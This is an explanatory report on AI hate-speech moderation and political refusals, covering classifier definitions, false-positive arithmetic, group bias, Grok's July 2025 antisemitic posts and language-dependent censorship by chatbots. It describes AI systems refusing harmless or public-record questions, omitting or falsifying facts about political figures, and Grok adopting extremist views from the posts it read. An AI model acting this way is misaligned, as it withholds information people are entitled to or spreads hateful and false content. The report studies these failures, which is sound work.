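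Experts who write tests for hate detectors also have to decide where political opinion ends and hate begins. HateCheck, a widely used set of test sentences, labels "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave this sentence to a model called Hy4 Preview, which classified it as legitimate commentary on immigration policy. The sentence argues for keeping a whole group out of public office, which is a reason to call it hateful, but it also resembles arguments that politicians make openly. Some of the errors that such tests report are therefore disagreements about what counts as hate.

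### How developers define hate

Developers publish short definitions of hate for their moderation models, which check text from users or chatbots. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared four of them.

| Moderation model | What it treats as hate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on traits such as race, gender, religion, nationality or disability |
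| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Content that targets identity or protected attributes, including racial slurs and the promotion of discrimination |
| The Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard | A category for toxic language and hate speech, with no definition |

Meta's definition concerns people, so criticism of a religious doctrine should fall outside it. OpenAI's covers hate based on religion, so it is less clear whether a fierce attack on a faith would fall under it. Google's explicitly mentions racial slurs, so the history teacher's request is more likely to conflict with it, although the policy allows positive references to a protected group.

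Political opinion is not among the traits in OpenAI's definition of hate. A statement such as "Republicans are vermin" would come under the company's separate harassment category, which applies to any target. The distinction matters for political balance because a developer that blocked hate but allowed harassment would block an insult against Catholics or immigrants but allow the same insult against Republicans or Democrats.

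### Where systems exclude content

Developers can remove content before training begins. The simplest filters delete any text that contains a listed word, and others use a classifier to score each document. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on web text. One flagged sentence described a film character, an African-American drag queen who seemed to be based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Human annotators would have kept the sentence. If a filter removes many passages like this, the model learns less about the people they describe.

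Some developers also filter political material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers screened its training data for Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian-language web pages on certain topics mostly repeat the state's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. Without filtering, the data would give the model a false picture of what Russian speakers think. But filtering requires the developers to decide which topics and sources to screen, and it might make the model worse at recognising propaganda.

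Developers can train the model to refuse hateful requests by including refusals among the example answers or rewarding them in preference tuning. Because answers vary by chance, the model may still refuse a request once and fulfil it on the next attempt. A system prompt can add restrictions, but the model may misapply them. Content classifiers separately check both requests and answers.

The form of a refusal can help outsiders infer which part of a system produced it. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish error messages, canned replies repeated word for word across different questions, and refusals that the model writes itself. They attribute the errors and canned replies to separate filters, and the model's own refusals to its training. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a system prompt could also make a model give a canned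 reply.

Several layers of protection should let less hateful content through than one. If training and an output classifier each stop 90% of hateful answers and fail independently, only 1% get through. But hard cases tend to defeat several systems at once. Wang and Song found that four classifiers all misclassified the same item 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, although on many of these items the classifiers' criteria for hate differed from the benchmark's.

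Using both an input filter and an output filter can also block more innocent exchanges than using either alone. If each wrongly blocks 5% of them, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

### Why most blocked answers can be innocent

Most classifiers give a text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block it. Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are hateful. The filter catches 90 of the hateful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. About 85% of the 585 answers it blocks are therefore not hateful.

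Let p be the share of answers that are hateful, c the share of hateful answers the filter catches, and f the share of innocent answers it flags. The innocent share of everything it blocks is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

The result depends heavily on how common hateful answers are, even when the filter stays the same.

| Hateful answers in 10,000 | Hateful answers blocked | Innocent answers blocked | Innocent share of blocks |
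|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

Researchers often test classifiers on data like that in the last row, with equal amounts of hateful and harmless text. A filter can score very well in such a test, yet most of the answers it blocks can still be harmless in a product where hate is rare.

Raising the threshold reduces mistaken blocks but lets more hateful answers through. If a higher threshold caught only 70 of the 100 hateful answers and flagged 1% of the rest, the filter would wrongly block 99 answers instead of 495, but 20 more hateful answers would reach users. Whether that is a good trade is a judgment about how much harm a hateful answer does compared with a wrongly blocked one.

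Real classifiers can do worse than the one in this example. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table gives the services' results on a set of online comments, half of them toxic. The last column shows the result of the formula for those error rates, assuming that 1% of texts are toxic.

| Service | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Harmless share of blocks at 1% toxic |
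|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Google) | 20.9% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 89% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 96% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 97% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 98% |

Most chatbot output, such as recipes and computer code, is easier to classify than an argument in a comment section, so these services would flag a smaller share of it. Political answers are harder to classify because they often contain the same words as hateful content.

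A developer could send uncertain cases to human reviewers, but this only works if the classifier's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that language models were overconfident when they labelled hate speech, and that all of them had trouble with irony.

### Disagreement about identical sentences

Whether a filter blocks a sentence also depends on which company made the filter. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences that combined 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

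These averages exaggerate the disagreement because the scores don't share a scale. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.40, while Mistral's used a threshold of about 0.63. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as hateful on OpenAI's service but acceptable on Mistral's.

Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them about 0.03, a gap that different thresholds can't explain. Mistral's service seems to react to the group, and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about it. A filter that reacts to the group could block a historian's account of the Klan, and one that reacts to tone could let friendly propaganda through.

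The systems also differed on slurs in otherwise positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." For racial slurs, especially those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's service gave 0.02 to 0.14.

Political groups received less protection than most others. Across the systems, hateful sentences scored 0.82 on average when they targeted a sexual orientation, 0.74 for a religion and 0.56 for an ideology. OpenAI's service gave 0.81 to hateful sentences about Christians but 0.42 to those about "woke people". The lower score is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which covers religion but not political opinion, so it isn't evidence of a partisan lean. To test for one, researchers would have to compare matched groups on the left and right, such as socialists and libertarians.

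### Unequal treatment of groups

Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. In one test, half of 400 texts about Jewish people were harmless, but Google Natural Language labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic, which means it flagged at least 185 harmless texts. The services also tended to flag counter-speech, in which people challenge hateful remarks, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

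The services also missed hate that avoided obvious words. One example from the test data links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without mentioning race. On the dataset that contained it, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of toxic ones.

Texts about different groups also differ in other ways, so a gap in error rates could come from the texts themselves. Wang and Song removed this problem with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each of which they completed with seven different groups. For each group g, they calculated

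Δ_g = error rate for g − average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates

All four language models tested in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy above 95%. But Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences (about 10%) when they were about women, compared with about 1.5% when they were about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and smaller still for the other two models.

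The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 tended to classify "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but it treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. The first reading is reasonable, but the model should have applied it to every group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate to the prompt didn't remove the difference, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and one model missed more hateful sentences about them when the prompt included it.

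Hartmann and colleagues had found that moderation was most accurate for women, the opposite of Wang and Song's result. The two studies tested different systems, and only Wang and Song's comparison used identical sentences for every group. The newer models Wang and Song tested flagged harmless sentences at similar rates across groups, except where the sentences contained reclaimed slurs. Language models may have mostly stopped treating a group's name as hateful.

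Smaller models and cruder filters still seem to have the problem. Stranisci and colleagues ran three compact guardrail models on web sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68% and 44%. The two sets of sentences were not matched, so sexual content on some of the pages could explain part of the gap.

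Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of the ones the guardrails flagged. The rate of mistaken flags is probably lower in ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The annotators also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which was not the guardrails' task.

Language models and content filters still struggle to recognize reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 social media posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, and only two systems were more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed". Those two did so only after the prompt defined reclaimed and non-reclaimed use. WildGuard, which was designed to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, flagged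 every reclaimed post. The systems agreed least with community members about a slur that Black people have reclaimed.

When Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma an instruction that reclaimed language doesn't violate its policy, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction therefore helped less than the drop for reclaimed posts suggests, because part of the improvement came from lower scores for both kinds of post, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging.

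### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk had announced a "significantly" improved Grok four days earlier. Maginative reports that xAI traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and that it lasted 16 hours.

xAI apologised that Friday. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed "deprecated code" that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Users had also supplied some of the hateful material in the case of Microsoft's Tay, but Grok read it in the posts it was replying to.

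The explanation accounts for the sudden start, but the update can't have been the only fault. Good training should have kept Grok from adopting the views in extremist posts it read. An output classifier should then have stopped any praise for Hitler, which is far easier to recognise than irony or a reclaimed slur. In a statement reproduced in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, xAI said it had since acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that Grok's replies had previously been checked weakly or not at all.

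Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, likewise thought a real solution would probably require retraining, and described new filters and prompt changes as "Band-Aids".

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok had also denied the Holocaust in May, during the episode that xAI blamed on an unauthorised prompt edit. In both months, changing something outside the model itself was enough to produce hateful posts. Developers can't prevent every bad edit, so they need other safeguards that still work after one is made.

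### Refusals that depend on language

Filters meant for hateful or false content can also suppress ordinary political information. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) about Russian politics in three languages. Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English, even when Google Search provided the information.

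Bard's refusals largely matched censorship guidelines from the Russian authorities, according to data leaked from the Russian technology company Yandex. This doesn't show that Google followed those guidelines, because it may have been worried about errors, which the chatbots made more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. But that worry should have applied to Putin's opponents too, and Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about them.

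Noels and colleagues looked for such patterns in 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, but they were not spread evenly. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused more often than other Western models, especially about Americans and people from other developed countries.

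The refusals were therefore often concentrated on domestic politics, where a company has the most to fear from regulators and the press. Noels and colleagues also counted replies in which a model said it didn't know the person, so some refusals had innocent causes.

A model can also answer but leave out something important, which Noels and colleagues call soft censorship. They counted an omission when a model left out a detail, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models describing the same person mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such details. Its answers were also shorter than most, which left less room for them. Another weakness of the method is that it judges completeness by what most of the models mention, and those models are mostly Western.

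### What Chinese law excludes

China requires developers to exclude political content. Rules that took effect on August 15, 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. This puts criticism of the government in the same category as material that most countries would prohibit. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and 238 services completed the process in 2024. These companies must also screen for illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

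Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

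Training data could explain part of the difference, because Chinese censors have removed much of this information from the Chinese web. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, describe how a model trained on censored text can absorb the censorship without any rule to refuse. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese.

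Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than where the model came from. This suggests that the data aren't the whole explanation, since Chinese models would then have answered far more freely in English. The gap between Chinese and other models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't prove it. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less often.

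Exclusion on this scale can affect harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. Companies outside China that build products on Chinese models could pass such gaps on to their own users without knowing it.

### Election questions in 2026

In 2024, Google began restricting Gemini's answers about elections "out of an abundance of caution", Field reports in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. The restriction went well beyond voting advice. Gemini wouldn't discuss the attempt on Donald Trump's life that July, even though the event was public record, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

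AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini’s Political Responses* later described Google as an exception because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved toward fuller answers. By 2026 the evidence on Gemini was mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in almost every answer in the Washington Post's test, but refused nearly all of Barmettler's questions about Swiss referendums. The Post used an API, so its results don't show which restrictions remain in the Gemini app.

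OpenAI and Anthropic want their chatbots to answer election questions. OpenAI announced in October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT would show American users registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. Anthropic said in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it aims for Claude to give comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers about parties and candidates.

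CITP's audit found that ChatGPT still rarely tells people how to vote. Its restriction on discussing elections has therefore narrowed to choosing between candidates, where users' values matter most.

### Is refusing neutral?

Developers who worry about political bias may see refusal as the safe option. The case for calling it neutral depends on three premises:

1. A refusal takes no position.
2. The chatbot refuses comparable questions about every side.
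3. The missing information would not have helped one side more than another.

A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" takes no position, but longer refusals sometimes take one. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, then added that everyone must obey the law. The reply gave the user no useful facts but still conveyed the government's view of Wei.

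A system can refuse evenly, as Gemma did on abortion, but many don't. Claude's refusals on abortion depended on the user's politics, and Bard's refusals about Putin depended on the language of the question. A low overall refusal rate can hide such differences, so testers need to compare the rates for matched questions.

A chatbot that refuses questions about both sides equally can still favour one of them, depending on what else people can read and hear. Suppose it declines every question about a government and its jailed critics. The government can still reach people through state television, while the critics have lost one of their few remaining channels. In a country with a free press, a chatbot that refused to discuss the minimum wage would do little to favour either side, because both have many other ways to make their case.

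Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, openly gave a different reason for refusing. When asked in 2024 why Russian chatbots dodged questions about the war in Ukraine, he said that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would probably have led to a ban (The Moscow Times, 2024). His reason was self-protection, and the authorities who could impose the ban were a party to the war.

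An assistant can also refuse questions in one language and repeat propaganda in another. An author writing in the Kyiv Independent tested Yandex's assistant Alice on seven established facts about the war and reports that it refused 86% of questions in English and endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers. With only seven questions, 86% may mean six of them, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

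The better defence of refusal is that it avoids inaccurate answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Someone given the wrong polling date could miss the chance to vote, so a chatbot that can't answer reliably should not guess. This argument supports caution wherever errors are common, whichever side the facts favour. It also supports directing people to a reliable source, as OpenAI does with Democracy Works, because that helps voters more than a bare refusal.

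A chatbot can decline to pick a side on a question of value and still set out the evidence and the main arguments. Timoneda counts such a reply as a refusal, but it withholds far less than an error message does. When researchers report a single refusal rate for both, readers can't tell which one users received.
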